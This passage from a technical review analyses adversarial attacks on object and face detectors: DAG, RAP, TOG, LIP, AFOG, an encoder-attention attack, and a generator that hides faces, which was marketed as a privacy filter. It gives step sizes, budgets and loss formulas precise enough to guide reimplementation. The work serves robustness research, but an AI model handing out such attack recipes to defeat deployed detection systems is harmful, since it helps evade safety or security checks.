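$$g_m = \sum_{n\in T_m}\nabla_{x_m}\left[Z(x_m,n)_{l'_n} - Z(x_m,n)_{l_n}\right],\qquad x_{m+1} = x_m + \frac{0.5}{\|g_m\|_\infty}\,g_m$$

The attack ends when the active set is empty or after 150 steps.

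Suppose a proposal's true label is "dog" and the wrong label chosen for it is "train", with logits of 6 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 1 for "train". After some steps the logits might be 3.5, 4 and 3. The detector now labels the proposal "cat", so the proposal leaves the active set even though "train" never had the highest logit. Like Bose and Aarabi's hinge, the active set stops a proposal from contributing once its label is wrong. But DAG has no distance term to pull the image back towards the original, so a proposal can return to its true label only as a side effect of steps taken for other proposals. It then rejoins the active set.

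DAG has no budget either. 150 steps of 0.5 could change a pixel value by 75, but the attack on a VGG-16 detector took 41 steps on average, which limits the change to about 21. The actual perturbations were far smaller, with a root-mean-square size of 0.0015 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 0.4 of a grey level across the three colour channels together. In an image with a perturbation of that size, at least four in five values must change by less than half a level, so rounding to whole numbers would erase those changes. Xie and colleagues found that cutting values off at 0 and 255 had little effect, but they report no test with rounding.

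They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007:

| Backbone | Training data | mAP before | mAP under DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 |
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 |

With both backbones, the detector trained on more data was more accurate on clean images but less accurate under attack. Fewer than 1% of images still had active proposals at the step limit. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, the mAP of the first VGG-16 detector was 68.68, almost the same as without an attack. The attack therefore depends on the pattern of the perturbation, since size alone has almost no effect.

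### Attacking the region proposal network

Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) attacks only the first stage of the detector, which DAG does not attack. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) explain in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* that they chose this stage because many detectors share a few standard region proposal networks, and because the second stage cannot classify objects well if the proposals are bad.

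RAP minimises the sum of two losses over the positive proposals, which here means those with an objectness score s above 0.4 and an IoU above 0.1 with a real object. The label loss, the sum of log s, lowers the scores. The shape loss acts on the four numbers that fit an anchor to its object:

$$L_{\text{shape}} = \sum_j \left[(\Delta x_j-\tau)^2 + (\Delta y_j-\tau)^2 + (\Delta w_j-\tau)^2 + (\Delta h_j-\tau)^2\right]$$

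The sum again runs over positive proposals. Li and colleagues set τ to 100,000, a very large offset, so that the predicted box moves away from the object and has the wrong size. A shift of only half the box's width would make a detection count as wrong.

Each step has a fixed L2 length of 30:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(x_t - \frac{30}{\|g_t\|_2}\,g_t\right)$$

Here g is the gradient of the two losses together, and clipping keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. Li and colleagues stop the attack after 210 steps, or earlier if no positive proposals remain or the image's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) falls below 30 decibels. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of image quality based on the mean squared change, and 30 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 grey levels. On an 800 by 600 colour image the attack cannot reach this limit, because 210 steps of length 30 add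 up to at most 6,300, or a root-mean-square change of about 5 levels. All of their runs continued to step 210, so some positive proposals remained in every image.

The published settings also weight the two losses very unequally. With τ = 100,000, the slope of the shape loss with respect to each offset is about 200,000. The slope of the label loss with respect to the objectness logit is 1 − s, which is below 0.6 for every positive proposal. Each step has a fixed length, so only the direction of the combined gradient matters, and the shape loss should determine nearly all of it. If the published settings are accurate, RAP mainly attacks box positions and puts very little weight on the scores. Li and colleagues report no results for either loss alone, which could test this.

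On 3,000 images from COCO 2014, with an IoU threshold of 0.5, RAP reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 59.2 to 5.1. The drop was somewhat smaller with deeper backbones, from 59.5 to 10.5 for ResNet-50 and from 64.8 to 17.3 for ResNet-152. Gaussian noise lowered each detector's mAP by less than one point.

### Gradient steps on the detector's own losses

DAG and RAP both need proposals, so neither can be computed on a one-stage detector. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, avoid the problem by using the loss that trained the detector. TOG (short for targeted adversarial objectness gradient) is PGD with this loss in place of a classifier's:

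$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[x'_t - \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'_t}\mathcal{L}(x'_t, O^*)\right)\right]$$

O* is the list of detections that the attacker wants. The loss for YOLOv3 has parts for objectness, box position and class, so the attacker can choose the type of failure by setting O* and selecting which parts of the loss to include. The attack takes ten steps. On a scale of 0 to 1, the step size α is 0.008 (2 grey levels) and the budget ε is 0.031 (8 grey levels).

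For a vanishing attack, O* is empty. A candidate box with objectness C has a loss of −log(1 − C), whose slope with respect to the objectness logit is C. The slope for a box with an objectness of 0.95 is therefore nineteen times that for a box with 0.05. In the version of TOG that Chow and colleagues later used to compare attacks, fabrication maximises this loss instead of minimising it, so it first promotes the boxes that already look a little like objects.

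The original fabrication attack was different. It maximised the whole training loss against the detector's own clean output, which presumably spent part of each step on moving and relabelling boxes that already existed. For mislabelling, O* keeps the clean boxes but changes their classes, either to the most likely wrong class or to the least likely one. The mAP scores on PASCAL VOC show the effect of the revision:

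| Attack | YOLOv3, original | YOLOv3, revised | SSD512, original | SSD512, revised | Faster R-CNN, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.43 | 83.43 | 79.83 | 79.83 | 67.37 |
| Vanishing | 0.31 | 0.32 | 9.90 | 6.23 | 0.14 |
| Fabrication | 1.41 | 0.25 | 8.34 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| Mislabelling, most likely class | 4.58 | 3.15 | 2.22 | 2.53 | 2.14 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 1.73 | 2.80 | 0.77 | 1.20 | 1.44 |

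Targeting the least likely class gives the lower mAP in every column, even though it should be the harder target. This is because mAP does not measure whether the attacker got the class they wanted. Chow and colleagues counted that separately and found that fewer than 80% of objects received the least likely class, although nearly all received some wrong class.

TOG also differs from DAG and RAP in using only the sign of the gradient, not its size. Suppose the gradient at three pixel values is 4, −0.4 and 0.04. DAG changes the values by 0.5, −0.05 and 0.005, and RAP's changes have the same proportions. TOG changes them by 2, −2 and 2 levels, so the value with the least effect changes as much as the one with the most. TOG therefore alters nearly every pixel, while DAG altered about half on the same Faster R-CNN. But TOG makes large progress per step and needs only ten steps.

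### Interference between neighbouring faces

When an attack adds up the gradients of all objects in an image, those gradients can conflict. Yang, Wiliem and colleagues described this problem for face detectors in *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks* (2018). They attacked HR, a one-stage network that combines 25 detectors for faces of different sizes. An attack on HR has to defeat every detector that responds to a face.

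The conflict arises because each output of the network depends on a wide patch of the image, called its receptive field. A pixel's influence falls off from the centre of this patch roughly like a bell curve, and the central area with most of the influence is called the effective receptive field. The gradient for one face has the same shape, so its tail extends over nearby faces. Suppose that hiding face A requires a certain pixel to become brighter, with a gradient strength of 3, and that hiding each of four neighbouring faces requires it to become darker, with a strength of 1. The sum is −1, so the pixel becomes darker, which works against hiding A. With two neighbours, the sum would be 1 and the pixel would become brighter.

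Yang and colleagues tested this on artificial images. They took 50 faces, shrank each to 30 by 30 pixels and copied it onto a blank background in a grid with 40-pixel spacing. The attacks were a repeated form of FGSM and an adaptation of DeepFool, a method that takes steps proportional to the gradient instead of its sign. Both hid a lone face every time. With 16 copies, repeated FGSM hid 34% of the faces and DeepFool hid 67.5%. With 81 copies, the rates fell to 18.3% and 11.0%.

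If overlapping perturbations are the cause, moving the faces apart should help. With 16 faces, doubling the spacing to 80 pixels raised DeepFool's success rate from 67.5% to 99.7%. For repeated FGSM, even a spacing of 160 pixels raised it only from 34% to 38.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepFool's sparser perturbations. FGSM's sign function probably explains this, since it makes the perturbation as large at the faint tail of each face's gradient as at the centre, so the perturbation weakens little with distance.

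Their remedy, Localized Instance Perturbation (LIP), computes a separate gradient for each face i and multiplies it by a mask C, which is 1 inside that face's effective receptive field and 0 elsewhere. The step is then

$$-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_i C_i\odot\nabla_x L_i\right)$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The masks are squares of 80 pixels for small faces and 140 for large ones. The cost is one backward pass per face. A cheaper variant, LP, adds up all the gradients in a single pass and then sets the result to zero outside the masks. This removes the changes between faces, but inside each mask the tails of all other faces remain.

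With 81 faces, LP hid 51% of them and LIP hid more than 90%. Some interference remains with LIP in this test because its 80-pixel square masks overlap when faces are 40 pixels apart. If that spacing is measured between centres, a pixel in the middle of the grid lies inside four masks, so its update combines four gradients, which is still much better than combining 81.

On real photographs, the benefit of separate gradients depends on how crowded the scene is. On the FDDB dataset, which averages fewer than two faces per image, the uncropped attack hid 53.9% of the detected faces, LP hid 94.9% and LIP hid 94.6%, so the crop alone was enough. On the "hard" faces of WIDER FACE, which includes images of large crowds, the uncropped attack hid 40.6%, LP 62.1% and LIP 69.5%.

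The effect was smaller in absolute terms when Yang and colleagues attacked the region proposal network of Faster R-CNN on 300 COCO images, which averaged 15 objects each. Measured against the detector's output on the clean images, average precision was 6.9% under the uncropped attack and 1.9% under LP. They did not try LIP because the network produces hundreds of proposals for each object, which would have required too much computation. TOG steps along the sign of a loss summed over the whole image, and neither it nor DAG has any protection against this kind of interference.

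### Learning where to perturb a detection transformer

Perturbations made on convolutional detectors carry over poorly to detection transformers such as DETR, so a strong attack has to compute gradients through the transformer itself. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. Their attack, AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient), keeps TOG's projected signed steps but splits the perturbation into two arrays of the same size as the image:

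$$x' = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x + A\odot P\right)$$

P is a perturbation that starts as random noise within the budget. A, the "attention map", is a set of weights that belongs to the attack rather than the detector. It starts at 1 everywhere and is meant to strengthen the perturbation where the detector is most vulnerable. At each of ten steps, AFOG computes a loss from the detector's boxes and classes, then updates P with the sign of the gradient and A with a normalised gradient that preserves differences in magnitude.

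By the chain rule, the gradient for A is g · P, where g is the gradient of the loss at a pixel. The weight therefore rises where P already points in a harmful direction and falls where P points the wrong way, and it changes fastest where the loss is most sensitive. The projection limits this effect. With a budget of 8 levels, a perturbation of 6 and a weight of 1.5 would give 9, which the projection cuts back to 8. A higher weight changes nothing for pixels already at the limit, so much of the gain must come from weakening useless changes and from reaching the limit sooner elsewhere.

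Yahn and colleagues observe that the map first concentrates on the main objects and then spreads, sometimes to unexpected places such as the sky above a boat. They report that using the map improves the attack by up to 30.6%. The equations for AFOG add the gradient to A and P, but the pseudocode subtracts it. Addition is consistent with the text, which describes the attack as maximising its loss.

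On COCO, AFOG with ε = 8/255 cut the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone (DETR-R50) from 42.1 to 4.1. These scores average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so they are not comparable with the PASCAL VOC scores for DAG and TOG. AlignDETR, another of the twelve transformers tested, kept more of its accuracy under the general attack, falling from 51.4 to 18.1, but a vanishing variant, AFOG-V, reduced it to 1.6.

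### Corrupting the encoder's attention

*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed et al., August 2026) drops the detection loss altogether. It attacks the encoder, the part of a detection transformer that lets each position on the feature map gather information from the others. The encoder computes an attention logit for every pair of positions. A softmax turns each position's row of logits into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives a weighted average of the information at the other positions.

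The attack first runs the detector on the clean image and selects the positions inside boxes with a confidence above 0.5. For each position, it takes the row of attention logits in the last encoder layer and makes a corrupted copy. PGD then changes the image to minimise the mean squared difference between the actual rows and the corrupted ones, using ten steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255. AFOG uses the same budget and number of steps.

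Jayasundara and colleagues tried four corruptions. The second column of this table applies each to an example row with logits of 4, 1 and 0, and the last two give the resulting mAP on DETR-R50 and on DINO-Swin-L, a larger and newer detection transformer:

| Target | Example logits | Example weights | DETR-R50 | DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
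| Dispersion: all logits equal | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking: order reversed | 0, 3, 4 | 0.01, 0.27, 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak-suppression: peak moved to the lowest position | 0, 0, 4 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Permutation: random shuffle | 1, 0, 4 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.94 | 2.58 | 9.22 |

With random noise of the same budget, the two detectors scored 39.9 and 56.2. DINO uses deformable attention, in which each position reads from a few sampled points instead of the whole map. The attention weights still add up to 1, and the same corruptions apply.

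As in Carlini and Wagner's attacks on classifiers, optimising logits works better than optimising probabilities. Dispersion reduced DETR-R50 to 0.97 mAP when it targeted the logits, but only to 7.96 when it targeted the weights after the softmax. The choice of layer also matters. Of the six encoder layers, the last was the best target and the third was the worst, at 7.36 mAP. Attacking all six together gave 1.03 mAP.

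Jayasundara and colleagues conclude from the success of all four corruptions that the weakness lies in the attention itself, but their experiments do not isolate the attention. The attacker can change the attention only by changing the image, and those changes pass through the backbone first, so they also corrupt the features that the attention averages. A cleaner test would feed the altered features through the encoder with the attention weights of the original image and measure how much of the damage remained.

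They also describe their attack as the first to optimise encoder attention directly under a small, bounded perturbation. Earlier attacks on attention used visible patches. For example, *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam, 2025) reports that patches that redirect deformable attention reduced average precision on COCO to 0%.

The claim to be the strongest attack is less secure, because the comparison includes only the general form of AFOG. Adding the scores that Yahn and colleagues report for the vanishing variant changes the ranking:

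| Victim | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Encoder attention, dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |

The attack on attention clearly beats AFOG-V on the two DETR models. On the three DINO models, AFOG-V does better than dispersion, and the attack on attention leads only on Swin-L, where it reaches 1.44 with re-ranking. An attacker who can choose the corruption for each victim may well do better on the other models too, but Jayasundara and colleagues report re-ranking only for DETR-R50 and Swin-L.

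## Training a generator against a frozen Faster R-CNN

A learned attack optimises the weights of a second network instead of the image. Baluja and Fischer, who did this for classifiers in 2017, compare it to a change in artistic style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a painting. The original method ran gradient descent on every photograph, and a later one trained a network to approximate the result in a single pass. Baluja and Fischer's generators, called Adversarial Transformation Networks (ATNs), are the most similar to the one that Bose and Aarabi trained against Faster R-CNN.

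### Adversarial Transformation Networks

An ATN g learns to turn images into ones that a fixed classifier f assigns to a target class t. It minimises a joint loss over the training images:

$$\sum_i \beta\, L_2\big(g(x_i),\,x_i\big) + L_2\big(f(g(x_i)),\; r(f(x_i),t)\big)$$

The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The second compares the classifier's probabilities for the new image with an edited copy of its probabilities for the original. The reranking function r makes this copy by setting the target's probability to 1.5 times the highest one and rescaling the list to add up to 1. If a digit has probabilities of 0.7 for "3", 0.2 for "8" and 0.1 for "7", and the target is "7", the edited probabilities are 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. "3" stays ahead of "8", which should take a smaller change to the image than pushing both to zero. Neither term uses the true labels, so an attacker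 can train an ATN on unlabelled images.

ATNs come in two forms. A perturbation ATN computes a change and adds it to the image. An adversarial autoencoder compresses the whole image and reconstructs it with the adversarial signal included.

Baluja and Fischer trained three designs of re-encoding generator on MNIST, with a separate network for each target digit. At β = 0.005, the three designs succeeded on 78% to 84% of digits, and the original class stayed in second place in at least 93% of those successes. Giving the generator the classifier's internal activations as an extra input changed the success rates by less than three percentage points. At least on MNIST, the gradients during training seem to give a generator enough information about the classifier.

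The two forms differed much more on ImageNet, where the victim was Inception ResNet v2, a strong classifier at the time. These are the percentages of 1,000 validation images that it assigned to the target class:

| Form | Generator design | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Base-Deconv | 66.0 | 56.5 | 0.2 | 43.2 |
| Perturbation | Conv-FC | 79.9 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 85.6 |
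| Re-encoding | Base-Deconv | 83.0 | 92.1 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Re-encoding | Resize-Conv | 69.8 | 61.4 | 91.1 | 80.2 |
| Re-encoding | Conv-Deconv | 56.6 | 75.0 | 87.3 | 79.1 |

The Base-Deconv design appears in both forms, and its average rises from 41% to 88% when it re-encodes the image. The failures on "volcano" are odd because Baluja and Fischer chose the training settings by testing on that class. All twenty generators shared one learning rate and one β, so part of the gap may come from settings that suit re-encoding.

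The higher success rates also come with more visible changes. The re-encoding networks smoothed sharp edges because they could not redraw them exactly. They also sometimes left a checkerboard pattern, and they placed much of the adversarial signal in detailed areas, where the redrawn image was already inaccurate. The perturbation networks left most pixels nearly untouched, but they learned to ignore their input and add almost the same pattern to every image. One drew a faint piece of a soccer ball in the lower left corner each time.

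The MNIST generators were much less effective against classifiers other than the ones they were trained to attack. One succeeded on 82.5% of digits against its target classifier, but on 7.7% to 28.9% against four others, including 15.7% against one that differed from the target only in its random starting weights. A generator trained against three classifiers at once succeeded on 34.7% and 64.1% of digits against the two it was not trained on, compared with 15.7% and 28.9% for the first generator. Baluja and Fischer label both generators as the same design, but the first one's figures are identical to those they report elsewhere for a different design, so some of the improvement may come from a change of design.

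### The training loop for the face detector

Bose and Aarabi use the perturbation form. Their detector is a Faster R-CNN that they trained beforehand on unaltered images, and its weights stay fixed throughout. One training step works as follows:

1. Pick a face image x at random, resize it to 600 by 800 pixels and pass it through G, which outputs δ.
2. Add δ to x and clip the result to the valid range to get x'.
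3. Run the detector on x' to get a face logit and a background logit for each of up to 2,000 proposals.
4. Discard every proposal with a face probability of 70% or less.
5. Compute the loss, which is the squared norm of δ plus λ times the hinge sum over the remaining proposals.
6. Backpropagate the loss through the detector to x' and on into G, and update only G's weights θ.

The loop then computes a new δ for the same image with the updated weights, repeating this for several steps before moving on to another image.

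Leaving clipping aside, the gradient in the last step is

$$\nabla_\theta L_G = J^\top\Big(2\delta + \lambda\sum_{i}\nabla_{x'}\big[Z(x'_i)_{\text{face}} - Z(x'_i)_{\text{background}}\big]\Big)$$

The sum runs over the remaining proposals, and J is the matrix of derivatives of G's output with respect to its weights. The expression in brackets is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A per-image attack with the same loss would also compute this gradient, then subtract a multiple of it from the image. Training instead multiplies it by Jᵀ to convert it into a change in G's weights.

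This conversion loses precision because the pixels share weights. For example, a toy generator might multiply each pixel value by a single weight w, and an image might have just two pixels, with values 1 and 2. If the pixel gradient is (3, −1), a per-image attack lowers the first value and raises the second. The gradient for w is 3 · 1 − 1 · 2 = 1, so training lowers w and with it both values. The loss still falls, but more slowly, because the second pixel moves in the wrong direction. A real generator has far more weights and can follow the pixel gradient much better, but it must use the same weights for every image.

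### Why weak proposals were dropped

Bose and Aarabi added the 70% filter because their detector produced many low-confidence proposals, which gave the generator a poor training signal. A likely reason is that the hinge has the same slope for every proposal still classed as a face, however narrowly. Suppose an image has 20 proposals at 99% confidence and 200 at 55%. The 200 weak proposals supply 91% of the terms in the gradient, although a detector with a 70% threshold would report none of them. After filtering, the whole gradient comes from the 20 boxes that could appear in the output.

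The hinge is already zero for proposals below 50%, so the filter can only affect those between 50% and 70%. The filter is also another reason to think the sign in the printed loss is a mistake, because with that sign every proposal that passes the filter would contribute zero.

Bose and Aarabi do not specify whether the filter uses the scores from before or after the perturbation. If it uses the scores from after, a proposal stops contributing to the loss once its score falls to 70%, so the loss does not push the score any lower.

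### Why one step per image was not enough

Baluja and Fischer trained their ImageNet generators for 6,400 steps on batches of 20 images, about a tenth of the training set, so each generator trained on any given image at most once. Bose and Aarabi found that one step per image did not work for a detector. They call several steps crucial and sometimes continued until the loss converged. They also observed that training longer on an image led to smaller perturbations, but they give no figures for either effect.

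This could be because other proposals on the face may still be above 70% after each step, and the generator gets a gradient for those only if it keeps training on the same face.

The perturbation also shrinks mainly after the detector stops detecting the face, when only the distance term still affects the loss. With one step per image, an untrained generator would rarely reach this phase, which fits the observation that training longer on an image made the perturbations smaller.

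Taking many training steps in a row on one face adapts the weights to that face, possibly at the expense of others. Training programs normally shuffle and mix images to avoid this. Bose and Aarabi do not report how many steps they took per image or how many images they used.

### The printed stopping rule

The pseudocode repeats the loop while the squared norm of δ is above a threshold T *and* the detector still finds a face. The loop therefore ends as soon as either condition fails. A rule that continues while either condition holds would behave differently in two of the four possible cases:

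| State after a step | Printed rule ("and") | Alternative ("or") |
|---|---|---|
| Large perturbation, face detected | continue | continue |
| Large perturbation, no face detected | stop | continue and shrink it |
| Small perturbation, face detected | stop | continue and strengthen it |
| Small perturbation, no face detected | stop | stop |

Under the printed rule, a generator that starts with very faint outputs gets only one step per image, because its perturbation is already below T. Later, when its outputs are larger, the loop ends as soon as the detector stops finding the face, before the perturbations can shrink. Bose and Aarabi, however, describe several steps per image and perturbations that become smaller with more time, so they probably used the "or" rule or something close to it.

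The alternative needs a limit on the number of steps, since some faces may have no perturbation that is both small enough and effective. The pseudocode includes a limit, M, but never increases the counter m, so the limit has no effect as printed. It also counts a proposal as a face whenever "face" is the most likely class, without applying the 70% filter. Anyone reimplementing the attack has to resolve these points and choose values for T, M and the step size, which Bose and Aarabi do not give.

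### The test on 600 faces

The detector started from a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, and Bose and Aarabi then trained it for 14 epochs (passes through the data) on WIDER FACE. They tested the attack on 300-W, a benchmark for locating facial landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, with 300 indoor and 300 outdoor images. They used the version in which each image is cropped around a face. The detector considered up to 300 proposals per image, and the number of faces it found depended on the confidence threshold:

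| Threshold | Faces found in the originals | Faces found under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 599 | 8 |
| 60% | 599 | 4 |
| 70% | 597 | 3 |
| 80% | 595 | 2 |
| 90% | 593 | 1 |
| 99% | 563 | 0 |

At the threshold used in training, the attack reduced the share of faces detected from 99.5% to 0.5%, or three detections in 600 images. If those images were a random sample of similar photographs, this result would be consistent with a true detection rate under attack of about 0.1% to 1.5%.

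The result at 50% is more informative because an attack that pushed each face's score just below the training threshold would succeed at 70% but fail at 50%. Only five more faces were detected at 50%, so for nearly all images the generator lowered the scores well below what the filter required. A defender therefore gains very little by lowering the detector's threshold.

It is less certain whether the generator can attack unfamiliar faces. Bose and Aarabi claim that it generalises to new images, which is the central claim for a learned attack, but they do not say which images they used to train G. They name WIDER FACE as the detector's training set and 300-W as the test set. The results cover all 600 test images, so G either trained on other images, perhaps also from WIDER FACE, or was tested on images it had already seen. If it trained on other images, the result is good evidence of generalisation,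 even across datasets; otherwise, it shows only that one network can store or compute effective perturbations for 600 known faces.

The size of the perturbations is also unknown. Bose and Aarabi call them largely imperceptible and magnify them tenfold in their example images to make them visible, which suggests that they are faint. But they report no norm or similarity score and do not give the λ used for the main result, so the success rate is hard to judge. Unlike Li and colleagues, who attacked region proposals, they also do not test random noise of the same size.

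Bose and Aarabi also report no success rate for any other attack on the same detector. They compare their generator with FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack only on computing time. If the detector was easy to fool, a single FGSM step could also have hidden most of the faces.

The task was also simpler than most object detection tasks. The detector had one class besides background, and each cropped image centred on one face, so the test could not show the interference between neighbouring faces that Yang and colleagues found. In a street scene with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the generator would have to hide many objects of different classes at once.

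The paper does not describe the generator's layers, so readers cannot repeat the experiment exactly from the paper alone. Roberts (2018) reported in *Here's a New Way to Trick Facial Recognition* that Bose had shared the code on his GitHub page, but searches found no such repository.

### Presentation as a privacy filter

The attack became known as a way to protect photographs from facial recognition. U of T Engineering (2018), the news service of the researchers' faculty, announced it as a "privacy filter" that people could apply to pictures before posting them. The filter is meant to prevent identification by preventing detection, since recognition software usually has to find a face before it can identify the person.

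The announcement claims that the filter also disrupts image search and the estimation of emotion and ethnicity, none of which Bose and Aarabi tested. It also describes two networks trained against each other, with the detector becoming increasingly robust, whereas the detector in the experiment was frozen. Aarabi gave a similar description to Communications of the ACM, in which both networks improve as they train.

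The generator hid 99.5% of faces from a detector with fixed weights, a much weaker result than hiding that many from a detector that had learned to resist it. The paper's phrase about updating G "in tandem with the target model" is ambiguous, but the paper states elsewhere that the detector's weights remain fixed, and the pseudocode updates only θ. Bose also explains in TUN's *New 'Privacy Filter' Protects Online Personal Information* that the detector has no knowledge of the generator. He called the paper a starting point and did not claim to defeat every face detector.

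According to Roberts, the tool worked only against systems trained on publicly available data, not against proprietary ones such as Facebook's. Bose nevertheless founded a company, FaceShield (2018), which launched a website with three filters. The company claimed that "Subtle" kept the photograph as close as possible to the original and could defeat certain detectors, while "Medium" and "Intense" defeated many more but changed the image more noticeably. It published no figures to support this, but the claim suggests that the near-invisible changes in the paper did not carry over well to other detectors.

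Nicholas Carlini raised a more basic objection in Communications of the ACM. Anyone can retrain a detector on photographs altered in the same way, and photographs that have already been posted stay as they are. He thought the filter could hide a face from existing systems for a while, but not permanently. Bose accepted that the software would need regular updates.

### Training the opponent as well

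Two years later, in *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) trained a generator and a classifier together, so the generator's opponent also learns. In what they call the NoBox setting, the attacker cannot access the target model or even see its outputs, but knows what kind of model it is and has data similar to its training data. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers are assumed to know, places the work in a line of research that treats adversarial examples as a security game.

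The generator g and the classifier f pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\max_g\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb E\big[\ell\big(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y\big)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb E_{\text{clean}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the classification loss, z is a random input that lets the generator vary its attacks, and 𝓕 is the class of possible victims, such as all networks with a certain architecture. The generator can change each pixel value by at most ε. The second term, with weight γ, keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary images, as a real victim would be.

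Training against a classifier that also learns could help the generator find a pattern that works on more victims. Suppose one pattern fools victim A every time but victim B only 10% of the time, while another fools each of them 70% of the time. A generator trained against a frozen A learns the first pattern, which usually fails against B. If the classifier is also learning, it can change from A to B as soon as the generator relies on the first pattern, so the generator does better with the second.

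Bose and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, at which neither side can improve alone, provided that 𝓕 is convex and the generator can represent any function. Linear classifiers satisfy the convexity condition. For them, the best generator is x − yε · sign(w), where y is +1 or −1 and w contains the weights of a classifier trained to resist the attack. This is equivalent to applying FGSM to that classifier. Neural networks of a fixed architecture do not satisfy the conditions, so the theory motivates the method for them but does not guarantee an equilibrium.

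The experiments used small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a budget of about 8 grey levels, these were the victims' error rates when the attacker's own classifier had a different architecture:

| Attacker's classifier | Victim | No attack | Best rival attack | Adversarial Example Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Inception-V3 | 9.9% | 85.8% | 88.4% |
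| ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | 11.2% | 77.4% | 93.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 11.2% | 61.1% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 11.2% | 64.1% | 94.1% |

The attack's advantage over the best competing attack was much smaller when the attacker knew the architecture but not the exact training data (87.0% against 84.0%). Against a public CIFAR-10 model trained on adversarial examples, the attack raised the error rate from 12.9% to only 21.6%, while the best competing attack reached 17.2%.

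All the competing methods were per-image attacks on a frozen classifier, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of training the classifier from the benefit of using a generator. Separating them would require testing a generator trained against a frozen classifier under the same budget.

Bose and colleagues did not attack any detector, and they describe scaling the method to larger datasets such as ImageNet as a major challenge. Applying it to Faster R-CNN would require updating the detector as well as the generator at every step. Gittings (2021) alternates between training the two, with Faster R-CNN or the related Mask R-CNN as the detector. Its generator produces visible patches instead of faint perturbations, and the purpose is to make the detector more resistant to them.

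## What is gained and lost by optimising once for all images

Training a generator is a form of amortised optimisation, which trains one model to predict the solutions to many similar optimisation problems instead of solving each one separately. "Amortising" here means spreading the computation over all the problems. In an example from *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022), a network took 0.4 milliseconds to predict the solutions to a batch of 1,024 problems that arise when training an image model on MNIST. Solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

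### One minimisation instead of many

A per-image attack minimises a loss 𝓛(x, δ) over δ for one image x. The loss could be the squared norm plus the weighted hinge sum, as in Bose and Aarabi's attack. Training a generator instead minimises the average loss over all images by adjusting the generator's weights θ.

Whatever the weights are, G_θ(x) is one of the perturbations that a per-image attack could have chosen for x. Its loss therefore can't be below the minimum for that image, and the same holds for the averages:

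$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{\delta}\,\mathcal L(x,\delta)\Big]\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal L(x,G_\theta(x))\big]$$

The amortisation gap is the amount by which a trained generator's average loss exceeds the left-hand side.

Suppose there are three images of one pixel each, with values 0, 1 and 2, and the best perturbations for them are 0, 3 and 3. The loss is the squared distance from the best perturbation. A very simple generator can only compute a straight line, δ = a + bx, and its best choice is 0.5 + 1.5x. A universal perturbation, which is the same δ for every image, does best at 2:

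| Pixel value | Per-image δ | Generator's δ | Universal δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Average loss | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The order in the last row is expected, because a universal perturbation is equivalent to a generator that adds the same pattern to every image. Most networks can act as such a generator if every weight in the output layer except the biases is set to zero. The best generator therefore does at least as well as the best universal perturbation on the images it is optimised for. Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks were close to universal perturbations, since they added almost the same pattern to every image.

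Amos points out that if a model consists only of the array it outputs, and its training set contains a single problem, then training it is the same as ordinary gradient descent on that problem. A per-image perturbation is thus a universal perturbation trained on one image.

### Where the gap comes from

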